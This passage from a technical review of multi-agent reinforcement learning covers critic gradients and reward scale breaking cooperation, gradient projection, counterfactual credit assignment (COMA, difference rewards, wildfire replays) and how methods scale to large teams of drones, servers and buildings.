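Every run started from a cooperative actor and continued training in one of three ways. In the first, the critic's gradients also updated the layers it shared with the actor. The second kept the same critic but blocked its gradients from those layers. The third had no critic and learned from the observed returns.

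Hao and colleagues also multiplied all the rewards by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. This scaling doesn't change the agents' best strategies, and normalising the advantages cancels its effect on the actor's gradient, but it enlarges the critic's targets and errors. In one audited update, the actor's gradient on the shared layers had a length of about 0.15 at every scale, while the critic's grew from 0.22 to 8.51. At the largest scale, the critic's gradient was 56 times as large as the actor's.

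The first environment, MinEx, is a repeated trading game. Each agent is better at producing one of two goods, and both do well if they specialise and exchange, although an agent can gain in the short term by breaking the arrangement. The second, CleanUp-lite, is a small grid world where agents pick apples, which keep growing only if an agent spends time cleaning the river. Cleaning earns no direct reward. At regular intervals, the experimenters paused learning and tested the agents with unscaled rewards. They counted cooperation as lost after five failed tests in a row.

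In MinEx, each combination of version and scale had 60 runs, spread over three settings of the game. The runs used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, and limited the length of the total gradient. The table shows how many runs lost cooperation.

| Reward scale | Critic updates shared layers | Critic's gradients blocked | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
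| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

The CleanUp-lite experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent without a limit on the gradient, with 20 runs per combination. Cooperation was lost only when the critic updated the shared layers at scale 4, where 11 of 20 runs failed. Most of the other nine failed at least one test, and some runs recovered. The comparison at scale 4 was then repeated from the original actor and four slightly altered copies. In these repeats, 19 of 25 runs failed with the critic's gradients and none of 50 failed without them.

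Swapping the optimisers removed the pattern. At scale 4, the results were:

| Environment | Optimiser | Critic updates shared layers | Critic's gradients blocked | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinEx | Adam, limited gradient | 60 of 60 lost | 4 of 60 lost | 0 of 60 lost |
| MinEx | SGD, no limit | none lost | none lost | none lost |
| CleanUp-lite | SGD, no limit | 11 of 20 lost | 0 of 20 lost | 0 of 20 lost |
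| CleanUp-lite | Adam, limited gradient | 20 of 20 lost | 20 of 20 lost | 20 of 20 lost |

In CleanUp-lite with Adam, every run lost cooperation at every reward scale. At scale 2, the agents whose critic updated the shared layers even cooperated longest, averaging 60 updates compared with about 21 for the other two versions. Critic updates to the shared layers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to collapse.

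Hao and colleagues looked for the mechanism by moving the shared layers slightly in the direction of the critic's effect. In CleanUp-lite, this brought the agents closer to failure, as measured by return, apples collected and pollution. In MinEx, only the flow of goods clearly worsened, so the explanation is less well supported there.

When the actor and critic are separate networks, as in the MAPPO design described earlier, there are no shared layers for the critic to disturb. The critic can still affect the actor indirectly if training limits the combined length of their gradients. In the audited update at scale 4, the critic's gradient is so large that such a limit shrinks the whole gradient to about 1 per cent of its length, even with the critic's access to the shared layers blocked. Adam's adaptive steps can undo part of that shrinkage, and limiting the two networks' gradients separately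 would avoid it.

### Whose priorities projection follows

Opponents of projection can reply that it replaces the designer's objective with different priorities. The lifting game supports this objection. An agent that lifts more must collect less, so the two rewards' exact gradients point in opposite directions. When two agents each lift half the time, the gradients are +3 and −1, and following their sum leads the agents to the best outcome. PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero, and learning stops. Yu, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stall when gradients are exactly opposed, but they consider this unlikely with noisy samples. In this game, however, the gradients are opposed because each agent must choose between lifting and collecting.

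Giving lifting priority restores learning regardless of the reward for a lift. If the reward for a joint lift fell from 6 to 1, the two agents would still learn to lift, even though they would earn 2 by collecting. With more than two objectives, the combined PCGrad update can still harm one of them, as *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows with an example. The paper also finds that repeating the projections until no conflict remains makes the result depend on their order, which no designer chose. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step.

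*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) shows how much the choice of priority can matter with several agents. Each agent has separate value estimates for its own return and the team's average. When the gradients for these two returns conflict, the paper's method, FCGrad, follows only the gradient of the lower return, after removing the part that would harm the other. Kim and Sycara tested it with four seeds in games for two or four agents whose interests partly diverge.

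In the four-agent version of Cleanup, inequality between the agents' returns, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 0.22 with FCGrad, 0.27 with a plain weighted sum and 0.47 with PCGrad. The average return was about as high as with training on the team's return alone. In a coin-collecting game, however, one agent had far more opportunities than the other, and their returns could be equal only if it gave up coins, which lowered the team's total somewhat. FCGrad produced nearly equal returns there, which is desirable if the designer wants fairness but not if the goal is the highest total.

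Reward weights also express priorities, but a designer can read them directly, and they stay fixed unless someone changes them. Under projection, the effective weights change with every batch because they depend on the angles and lengths of the gradients. Projection with a stated priority is easier to defend when one objective does come first. Fang and colleagues treated usefulness and harmlessness as equals but put correct answers ahead of short ones when they trained a model on mathematics. For the drones, avoiding crashes could reasonably come before everything else, but distance and formation have no obvious order. Updating the actor from one critic at a time, as Eckel and Meeß do, doesn't settle which objective comes first either, because a later update can undo an earlier one.

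Projection may also be unnecessary in many cases. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat more complex methods in common supervised and reinforcement learning tests. It suggests that many of those methods work partly as regularisers. The TOPPO results fit this explanation, because layer normalisation improved performance on the hardest tasks far more than projection did. GCR-PPO's large gain on the running task is harder to explain this way, since removing the priorities while keeping the projection cut the gain from 79.7 to 30.5 per cent.

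## The case for measuring each agent's contribution

Balanced rewards and compatible gradients do not solve the problem of credit assignment. On one view, this is the main difficulty, and splitting the reward by source does not address it, because an agent still cannot tell from a shared reward what its own action changed. The remedy is to compare the team's result with what it would have been if that agent had acted differently.

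### Comparing with what would have happened

The oldest such comparison is the difference reward. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2024), in *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, define it as

$$D_i=G(\mathbf a)-G(\mathbf a_{-i},c_i)$$

where $G$ is the team's result, $\mathbf a_{-i}$ are the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as doing nothing. Computing it requires either a formula for $G$ or an extra simulation for each agent.

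*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which uses a learned critic instead. The critic $Q$ takes the joint action as input, and COMA compares the chosen action with the average over the agent's own policy, while holding its partners' actions fixed:

$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid o_i)\,Q(s,(a',\mathbf a_{-i}))$$

The lifting game with three agents shows how these signals differ. Each agent lifts half the time, so the average team reward is 2.25. The default action is to do nothing, and the critic is exact.

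| Joint action | Team reward | Shared advantage | Difference reward, lifter | Difference reward, collector | COMA, lifter | COMA, collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lift | 6 | +3.75 | 6 | – | +2.5 | – |
| Two lift | 1 | −1.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| One lifts | 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| All collect | 3 | +0.75 | – | 1 | – | +0.5 |

When two agents lift and the third collects, the shared advantage penalises all three equally. COMA puts most of the penalty on the collector, which could have completed a lift worth 6. The difference reward gives the collector +1, which does no harm because that agent would have received 6 for lifting.

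Lifting is worth 0.5 more than collecting under all three signals when averaged over the partners' actions. This holds for COMA because, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the amount it subtracts does not depend on the agent's own action and so cannot bias the gradient, though it can reduce noise. In this game, the variance of a single-round gradient estimate is 29 per cent lower with COMA's advantage than with the shared one. Four agents still learn to collect with exact credit, because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

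Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it also fails when a task rewards only joint success. If just one of three agents lifts, removing it doesn't change the team's score, so it gets no credit. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, describes an earlier remedy, D++, which adds imagined copies of the agent and measures how the score changes. Two copies of a lone lifter would complete the lift, so the agent could earn credit for lifting before its partners learn to help. Unlike COMA, D++ can change the direction of the expected gradient.

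The 2017 paper reported that COMA learned faster and reached better final results than other multi-agent actor-critic methods in StarCraft battles. It also warned that centralised critics become harder to train as teams grow. COMA later failed on the hidden-gift task described above.

### One value per agent

Additive value decomposition takes another route. It learns a value for each agent's own action and trains the sum to predict the team's return:

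$$Q_{\text{team}}(s,\mathbf a)\approx\sum_i Q_i(o^i,a^i)$$

This splits the value by agent, because each term takes only one agent's observation and action as input. The target still combines the distance and formation rewards. Unlike a split by reward source, a split by agent may not be exact, because the team's value may not be a sum of terms that each depend on one agent.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every subgroup only if the agents never interact. Agents in the lifting game do interact. For four agents that each lift half the time, the best additive fit predicts rewards of about 1.9 if all lift and 2.9 if all collect. The true rewards are 6 and 4, so the fit ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order.

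Credit can also go to groups. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents try new actions together and get an advantage of −5. Agent 1's new action would have been worth +5 if agent 2 had followed its usual policy. A shared advantage penalises both agents by 5, while COMA would give them 0 and −10. The paper's method, CORA, looks for a split in which no group receives much less than its actions are worth on average, such as +2.5 and −7.5. Agent 1 then keeps trying an action that a shared advantage would have discouraged.

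### Leaving out rewards an agent cannot affect

Spooner and colleagues proved that when agents have individual rewards, an agent's update stays unbiased if it leaves out the rewards that the agent's action doesn't influence. The difficulty is identifying those rewards.

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, let a critic learn this for MAPPO. The critic predicts each agent's future reward and gives every other agent an attention weight, which controls how much that agent's action can affect the prediction. If the weight that agent $j$'s prediction gives to agent $i$ is close to zero, training drops agent $j$'s rewards from agent $i$'s update. The remaining agents form agent $i$'s relevant set $R_i$, and the temporal-difference error becomes

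$$\delta_{i,t}=\sum_{j\in R_i}r^j_t+\gamma V_i(s_{t+1},\mathbf a^{-i}_{t+1})-V_i(s_t,\mathbf a^{-i}_t)$$

The value $V_i$ depends on the partners' actions but not on agent $i$'s own. A softer version multiplies each reward by its attention weight instead of keeping or dropping it.

In one test, 24 agents in three teams of eight travelled to their goals, with penalties only for hitting teammates. The critic learned to give near-zero weights to agents on other teams. Across seven tasks with five seeds each, the soft version outperformed every other method on all but one task, where QMIX did best. But if most agents affect each other, as drones in a tight formation do, the critic can ignore few of them.

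Kapoor and colleagues also adapted the method to a single shared reward by dividing the return among the agents in proportion to their average attention weights. This measure is rougher because an attention weight reflects how much an agent matters to the prediction, not whether its action helped.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, refine the idea by asking when an agent's action can first affect another agent. Their dependence graph has an edge from agent $j$ to agent $i$ wherever $j$ can influence $i$'s next state. Following the edges through time gives $T_{ji}$, the number of steps before $j$'s action can reach $i$. Agent $j$'s update then uses

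$$\sum_i\sum_{l\ge T_{ji}}\gamma^l r^i_{t+l}$$

The update includes an agent's own rewards from the start. If a drone's turn cannot affect a distant drone for 20 steps, the update leaves out the distant drone's rewards for those 20 steps and includes them afterwards. This is the same as training on local rewards if the graph has no edges between agents, and the same as training on the global reward if it has every possible edge. The lifting game has every edge because each agent affects the joint reward immediately, so the graph removes no rewards from the update.

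When the graph is unknown, a neural network predicts agent $j$'s action from both agents' states and agent $i$'s next state. If including $i$'s next state makes the prediction noticeably more accurate, the method adds an edge. Le and Ta tested this on six scenarios of level-based foraging, in which agents may have to cooperate to collect food. The table gives the average reward over the middle half of the runs.

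| Algorithm | Local rewards | Global reward | Learned dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Graphs based on the agents' actual distances did only slightly better than learned ones. On a variant of the Spread task with a known graph, the method matched or beat both kinds of reward. On SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, a learned graph did not improve results. Le and Ta point out that their learned graph is based only on the effects of actions and can miss the influence of another agent's state, such as its position. It also relies on an agent's own observations to show which agents can affect it.

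### Exact and learned credit in a wildfire

These methods estimate credit without checking it against the true effect of an action. In November 2026, Moghaddasi published a test in which the true effect can be measured. It uses a simulator called FLARE, in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with a different action but the same random events.

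Moghaddasi trained MAPPO with four kinds of feedback. The shared reward was the negative of the burning added at each step. The local reward counted the cells an agent treated that were burning or next to a burning cell. Simulator credit was an exact one-step difference reward, computed by replaying each step without the agent's firefighting. Learned credit came from a critic like COMA's. Moghaddasi used eight seeds for each kind. Lower burn scores are better. A second experiment required ground crews to carry water and allowed firebreaks to start from burned ground.

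| Feedback | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Exact simulator credit | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Learned credit | 27.0% | – |

Simulator credit beat every other kind of feedback in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. Learned credit did no better than the shared reward. In half of the runs with learned credit, the policy had stopped changing because its action scores had moved outside the permitted range, but removing the limit on scores didn't help.

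The critics' predictions explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the team's return. Yet the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the replays justified. Exaggerating by a constant factor would be harmless, because PPO rescales advantages. More worryingly, the critics ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training. They also gave credit in many situations where every action led to the same return in all the replays. Credit is the difference between two predictions, and an error that is small relative to the total return can be larger than that difference. The replays were too noisy to establish the correct ranking of actions.

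Simulator credit may have succeeded partly because it favours immediate results, and not only because it has lower noise. The replay covers a single step, so an agent gets no credit for fire that its firebreak stops later. An agent's action also changes the fire its partners face at the next step, so the amounts subtracted later depend on that action. The local reward also favours immediate results, and it beat the shared reward in every pair.

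### Contributions in teams of language models

Ben-Gal and Tong studied teams of language models in which several agents answer a question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Giving the reward only to the agent the router picked creates a bias. Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and both agents have the right answer. Agent 1 earns 0.8 on average, although the team would have done equally well without it. Agent 1 can earn more by taking selections away from an equally good partner.

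A contribution signal subtracts from the shared reward a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own answer. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that all such signals have the same expected gradient as the shared reward, so they can help only by reducing noise. If the contributions are estimated, they can add noise. Late in training, the average squared update was 0.48 times that of the shared reward with exact contributions, but 15.4 times with an estimate that divided by the router's selection probabilities. A confident router picks some agents very rarely, and dividing by their small probabilities produces very large updates.

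In teams of three trained on school mathematics problems across seven seeds, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with two contribution signals. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

In the nine-agent test, copies of the same agent were on one team and each was trained on a different signal, so luck affected them equally. The contribution signal measured how much the expected result would change if the agent were absent. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

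| Learning rate | Shared reward | Reward only for the selected agent | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

Ben-Gal and Tong chose the three lowest rates for the test in advance, and at those rates the contribution signal beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a rate of 0.00002, four of the ten copies trained on the shared reward lost more than 5 points of accuracy, while none trained on the contribution signal did. The contribution signal also beat rewarding only the selected agent in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that lead could be due to chance.

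The router in this test picked agents uniformly at random, which removed the bias described above and kept the contribution estimates stable. The result supports the argument about noise but provides little evidence about coordination, because the agents did not interact. It also comes from one small model and one set of problems.

### Credit and balance are different problems

Measuring each agent's contribution exactly does not correct an imbalance between reward sources. If a drone's action changes the team's distance return by 10 and its formation return by 1, a perfect difference reward keeps that 10-to-1 ratio. Balancing the sources still leaves each drone with a reward that combines the effects of the whole team's actions.

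To see how the two problems combine, suppose each of eight drones independently affects the team's advantages, with a standard deviation of 10 for distance and 1 for formation. The table shows how much of the variance in a drone's training signal comes from its own effect on formation.

| | Sources added unchanged | Sources rescaled to equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | 0.12% | 6.25% |
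| Drone's own contribution | 1% | 50% |

Rescaling the sources helps more here because their spreads differ so much. With 100 drones and a distance spread of only 2, measuring contributions would help more, multiplying the share by 100 while rescaling multiplies it by 2.5. Real formation rewards depend on combinations of drones, so the drones' effects do not separate this neatly.

A team needs both to balance its reward sources and to measure each agent's contribution when a large reward source hides a small one and the small one depends on several agents. Measuring contributions is enough if there is only one reward source, and balancing the sources is enough if agents have separate rewards and cannot affect each other's.

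Yliniemi and Tumer (2014) found, in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, that putting rewards on a common scale did not remove the need for credit assignment. In their game, 100 agents of two types choose among seven bars. One objective is to avoid bars that are too full or too empty, and the other is to mix the two types evenly. For every kind of reward they tested, Yliniemi and Tumer rescaled both objectives to between 0 and 1 before combining them. With equal weights on the objectives, agents trained on the global reward learned slowly, and agents trained on local rewards did poorly. Agents trained on difference rewards for each objective came close to their final performance after 1,500 of 15,000 rounds.

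In October 2026, Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two ideas in an actor-critic method. Their critic has one output per objective, and each output gives every agent its own counterfactual advantage:

$$A_i^k=Q^k(\mathbf o,\mathbf a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_i}\big[Q^k(\mathbf o,(a',\mathbf a_{-i}))\big]$$

The actor's update then uses a weighted combination of these advantages. One version, MO-COMA, does only this, while the full method also learns different weights for each agent and situation. Each task had two or three agents and two objectives, completing the task and saving energy. The scores summarise performance over many weightings of these objectives.

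| Task | MAPPO, state critic | MAPPO, joint-action critic | MO-COMA | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 38.2 | 39.3 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Formation | 42.6 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| Line | 41.2 | 41.3 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Reference | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 |

Counterfactual credit accounts for most of the gain over the joint-action critic, and the learned weights add little. But the experiment does not include COMA with a single summed objective, so it cannot show how much keeping the objectives separate contributed.

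Multi-objective difference evaluation avoids choosing weights in advance. Thakar and colleagues developed it for evolutionary training, which keeps a population of teams with different trade-offs between objectives. The method credits an agent's policy with how much the hypervolume, the area covered by the best trade-offs, shrinks when a default policy replaces it. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) reports improvements of up to 20 per cent in a task where simulated rovers must observe some targets together. This supports measuring contributions across several objectives, but the method selects and recombines whole policies, so the result doesn't carry over directly to MAPPO. Even within evolutionary training, *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations* (Yliniemi and Tumer, 2015) found that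 difference evaluations could greatly improve or destroy a team's performance, depending on where in the algorithm they were used.

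## Whether teams stay coordinated as agents are added

Several earlier arguments imply that coordination gets harder as a team grows. In the lifting game, each extra agent raises the share of lifters needed before lifting is worthwhile, and under a shared reward, each extra agent adds noise to everyone else's learning signal. If separate critics counter these effects, their lead over a single critic should widen as agents are added. The lead of Alon and Zhou's critic-per-drone method instead peaked at six drones and was much smaller at 14. Studies from 2026 tried other methods and far larger teams, but most measured only total return.

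### What a fair test needs

Testing the effect of adding agents requires keeping the task the same, which rules out some standard benchmarks. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding agents changes the robot's body, so scores for teams of different sizes are not comparable.

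Adding an escort drone changes the best possible score, even though the other drones stay the same. The formation reward is highest when every drone is exactly 1 unit from its three nearest neighbours. Eight drones can achieve this at the corners of a cube, and five can at the corners of two tetrahedra that share a face. In a team of three, each drone has only two neighbours, and the natural equivalent is an equilateral triangle. With the target at the centre, the drones' average distance from it is 0.58 for the triangle, 0.67 for the team of five and 0.87 for the cube. Eight drones in perfect formation therefore score worse on distance than three do, so a fair test would compare each team with the best score possible at its size.

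The scale of the reward also has to stay constant as drones are added. If three drones average −0.2 per step for 200 steps, their summed return is −120, while eight equally good drones get −320. Dividing by the number of drones fixes this, but it shrinks the crash penalty in larger teams because only the colliding drone receives it. A penalty of 200 amounts to 67 per drone in a team of three and 25 in a team of eight. Raising it to 500 for eight drones, as Eckel and Meeß do, brings it back to about 63 per drone, but makes it 2.5 times as large for a critic that covers only the drone that crashed. Giving every drone a penalty of 200 whenever one crashes would keep both scales constant, but it would also penalize drones for crashes they did not cause.

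Coordination needs its own measures, which must also account for team size, so a test should count collisions per pair of drones. The single-critic baseline should have as many parameters as the separate critics combined. Every team should get the same number of updates, unlike in Alon and Zhou's study, where larger teams got far fewer.

Claims about scaling also need more runs than ordinary comparisons do. Suppose scores vary between runs with standard deviation $s$, and each method has $m$ runs at each team size. The gap between two methods at one size then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. To show that the gap widens, a researcher has to compare the gaps at two sizes, and the standard error of that difference is

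$$s\sqrt{\frac{4}{m}}$$

With five runs it is about $0.9s$, so the gap would have to widen by roughly 1.8 standard deviations to stand out from chance.

### Local and team critics in the escort task

The escort experiments come closest to testing a single critic against a split one at several team sizes. Eckel and Meeß call their method Hierarchical Lead Critic (HLC). It builds on soft actor-critic, a method that reuses old experience and also rewards the policy for staying random. Each critic takes observations and actions as input, and a training step goes as follows:

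1. The algorithm draws a batch of past experience and updates the critics that cover groups of agents.
2. It picks an agent at random, updates that agent's local critic, and uses this critic to update the agent's actor.
3. It samples a new action from the changed actor and updates the actor again with the critic of the next larger group, until it has used the widest one.
4. It moves on to the next agent, whose update takes account of the new policies of the agents before it.

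Each actor is updated for the smallest group first and the largest group last. The escort experiments seem to use only two levels, with a local critic for each drone and one critic for the whole team. A local critic learns from the average of its drone's distance and formation rewards, and the team critic learns from the sum of these averages over all drones.

The two main baselines were HASAC, which has only a centralised critic, and ISAC, which has only local ones. Each method had five runs of 500,000 environment steps at each team size. HLC reached the highest return with three, five and eight drones. ISAC also did well. HASAC performed poorly even with three drones, and with eight it failed in the way described earlier. HLC still had the highest return with eight drones when each could see only its two or four nearest neighbours, and also under the lower crash penalty of 320.

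HLC still beat both baselines when it used their simple actor, so its more elaborate actor network could explain only some of these differences. Giving the baselines more gradient steps per batch did not help. On Simple Spread, where most of the reward is shared, ISAC fell behind and HLC was about level with HASAC. Local critics therefore seem to help most when an agent's own reward is already aligned with the team's goal, as in the escort task.

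Eckel and Meeß argue that updating the actor from one critic at a time avoids gradient conflict. Let $g_L$ and $g_T$ be the gradients from the local and team critics, and $\eta$ the step size. Two successive plain gradient steps give

$$\theta+\eta\,g_L(\theta)+\eta\,g_T\big(\theta+\eta\,g_L(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;\theta+\eta\,(g_L+g_T)$$

when the steps are small. This is the direction of the averaged gradient, taken twice as far. The order of the updates can matter only if the first step is large enough to change the second gradient.

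One test for gradient conflict used a version of HLC that averages the local and team critics' gradients and makes one update instead of two sequential ones. This version learned more slowly and less consistently than HLC, and its final performance was clearly lower on a surveillance task in which four drones spread out evenly around a target. The slower learning is weak evidence of gradient conflict, because the averaged version makes one optimiser step where HLC makes two. The averaged version still outperformed HASAC and ISAC, so combining local and team critics helped even without sequential updates.

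HLC splits its critics by agent and group, not by reward source. In the surveillance task, Eckel and Meeß define a local objective (the right altitude and spacing around the target) and a cooperative one (a common altitude and a good formation), but they average the two before any critic learns from them. They report returns and episode lengths but no separate formation error. One reward did dominate, since the crash penalty determined most of what HASAC's eight drones learned, but we cannot tell from these results whether a separate formation critic would have prevented that.

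### How much noise other agents add

Noise from teammates is easier to study at scale than coordination is. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, start from an approximation for the variance of one agent's gradient estimate under a shared reward:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g^i)\approx\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

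The first term comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from those of its $N-1$ teammates. In a one-step game where each of $N$ agents picks one of $N$ resources and all share the penalty for congestion, the measured variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. This increase of about 640-fold is well above the 375-fold maximum that the approximation allows.

Their remedy uses an engineering model of how the whole system should look, such as the ideal load on every server in a data centre. Let $x$ be the actual loads, $\tilde x$ the ideal ones, and $z^i$ the effect of agent $i$'s action on the loads. The method, DG-PG, keeps MAPPO's critic and changes only the advantage:

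$$\hat A^i_{\text{DG}}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat A^i-\alpha\,\langle x-\tilde x,\;z^i\rangle$$

If an agent's job adds 0.1 to a server that ends up 0.3 above its ideal load, the second term lowers the advantage by $0.03\alpha$. If the server ends up 0.3 below its ideal load, the term raises the advantage by the same amount. The term depends only on the servers that the agent's action affects, so its noise need not grow with team size. In the congestion game, the variance of the gradient from this term levelled off at about 2.

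In a cloud scheduling task, DG-PG and MAPPO performed about equally with two agents. With five, DG-PG's best reward was −11.0 and MAPPO's was −21.6, although MAPPO trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. With ten, their best rewards were −9.7 and −29.4. DG-PG had the engineering model, which MAPPO lacked, so the gap reflects the value of that information as much as the harm done by noise.

The largest teams had 1,500 agents. Yang and Liu left MAPPO out of these tests because it failed to converge, and compared DG-PG with conventional controllers. In cloud scheduling with 1,500 agents, DG-PG scored −10.41, slightly better than the −10.66 of a central dispatcher that monitors every server. With ten agents, the dispatcher did better, scoring −12.15 to DG-PG's −13.19. In a second task, in which generators share the demand for power, DG-PG beat both conventional controllers at every size from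 10 to 1,500 agents.

Yang and Liu prove that the best choice of $\alpha$ keeps the variance constant as the team grows. That choice approaches 1, but their large experiments fix $\alpha$ at 0.9, which leaves 1 per cent of the shared return's variance. Going by the congestion game's figures, that is about 57 with 1,500 agents, compared with 1.6 from the guidance term. The noise therefore still grows with the team, though from a much lower starting point. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the agents would learn almost entirely from the engineering model and hardly at all about any reward it leaves out.

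The proofs also assume that moving towards the ideal state always improves the expected return. This is false in the four-agent lifting game if the ideal state is all four agents lifting, because when each agent lifts half the time, lifting slightly more often lowers the expected reward. Guidance could still pull the agents to the better outcome, but it would no longer be guaranteed to leave the original problem's solutions unchanged. For eight escort drones, the designer could use a cube of positions around the target as the ideal state. The designer would then have to decide which drone takes which corner when building the model, although that is much of what the team was supposed to learn.

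### Navigation with 10 and 20 agents

Another group of methods changes the actor. An ordinary policy for continuous actions spreads its choices around a single average, which suits poorly a situation where an agent can pass an obstacle on the left or right but can't fly straight ahead. Li, Zhong and colleagues' method, OMAD, uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action in eight steps. Its successor, OMAF, presented in *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a flow policy that needs only one step. Both learn from a centralised estimate of the total return, without splitting it.

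The table shows returns on Cooperative Navigation, another name for the Spread task. HATD3, like HASAC, combines a centralised critic with a conventional actor.

| Agents | OMAF (flow) | OMAD (diffusion) | HATD3 | HASAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | −23.9 | −26.2 | −25.1 |
| 4 | – | −57.9 | −63.0 | −65.6 |
| 10 | −429.4 | −445.1 | −464.3 | −471.3 |
| 20 | −1,433.4 | −1,801.4 | −1,445.1 | −1,452.1 |

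OMAD performed best with three and four agents and came second with ten, but with 20 it was the worst of the six methods tested. OMAF had the best mean with ten and 20 agents, though its lead over HATD3 with 20 was less than 1 per cent, well within the variation between HATD3's three runs. The two papers give identical ten-agent results for OMAD, HATD3 and HASAC, including the standard deviations, although one reports five runs per method and the other three. The second paper is therefore probably not an independent repeat of the first.

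These returns cannot show whether coordination got worse between 10 and 20 agents. OMAF's return became 3.3 times as negative. If the return counts the distance to every landmark once, doubling the agents and landmarks would double the penalty for equally good coverage, so a 3.3-fold increase would mean worse coverage, more collisions or both. If each agent receives the penalty for all the landmarks and the return adds up the agents, equally good coverage would quadruple the penalty, so a 3.3-fold increase would be an improvement. Reporting the share of landmarks covered and the collisions per pair of agents would show whether coordination got worse. The constrained Spread experiment described earlier reported both, but with only ten agents and two runs per method.

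With 20 navigating agents, HASAC, which uses a single critic, performed about as well as any method tested, so team size alone does not explain why it failed with eight drones in the escort task.

### One shared limit for a thousand agents

Larger teams are possible when agents affect each other only through a common limit. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson consider buildings that schedule their own electricity use but share the capacity of one grid. Each building has a main return $V_0^i$, and the total consumption $\sum_i V_1^i$ must stay below $c$ on average. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into a separate objective for each building:

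$$V_0^i+\lambda\Big(\frac{c}{N}-V_1^i\Big)$$

Each building learns a policy that takes the multiplier $\lambda$ as an input, so it can respond to any value of $\lambda$ without further training. During operation, each building keeps its own estimate of $\lambda$ and exchanges that one number with its neighbours until they roughly agree. Buildings of the same kind can share one policy, and the work of training and running the system grows only in proportion to the number of buildings.

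With the exchange switched on, the buildings stayed within the grid's capacity and met their own needs, at a cost within 0.2 per cent of a central controller's. Without it, the buildings used the same policies and stayed within capacity only by putting off their demand indefinitely, which a test that checked only the capacity limit would have counted as a success.

The abstract refers to thousands of agents, but the experiments reach only 1,000. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list four earlier methods for constrained teams whose members directly affect each other, and the largest of those experiments had 20 agents. Those methods address a harder problem, because the new one requires that no agent's action changes another's state and that rewards are sums of individual terms. The paper lists multi-robot coordination as a case the new method excludes. Escort drones fail both conditions, because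 they can collide and the formation reward depends on several positions at once. The study is relevant to weighting two rewards in a large team, because the multiplier adjusts itself while the system runs, but it includes no reward that agents must learn to obtain together.

### Language-model swarms of up to 16

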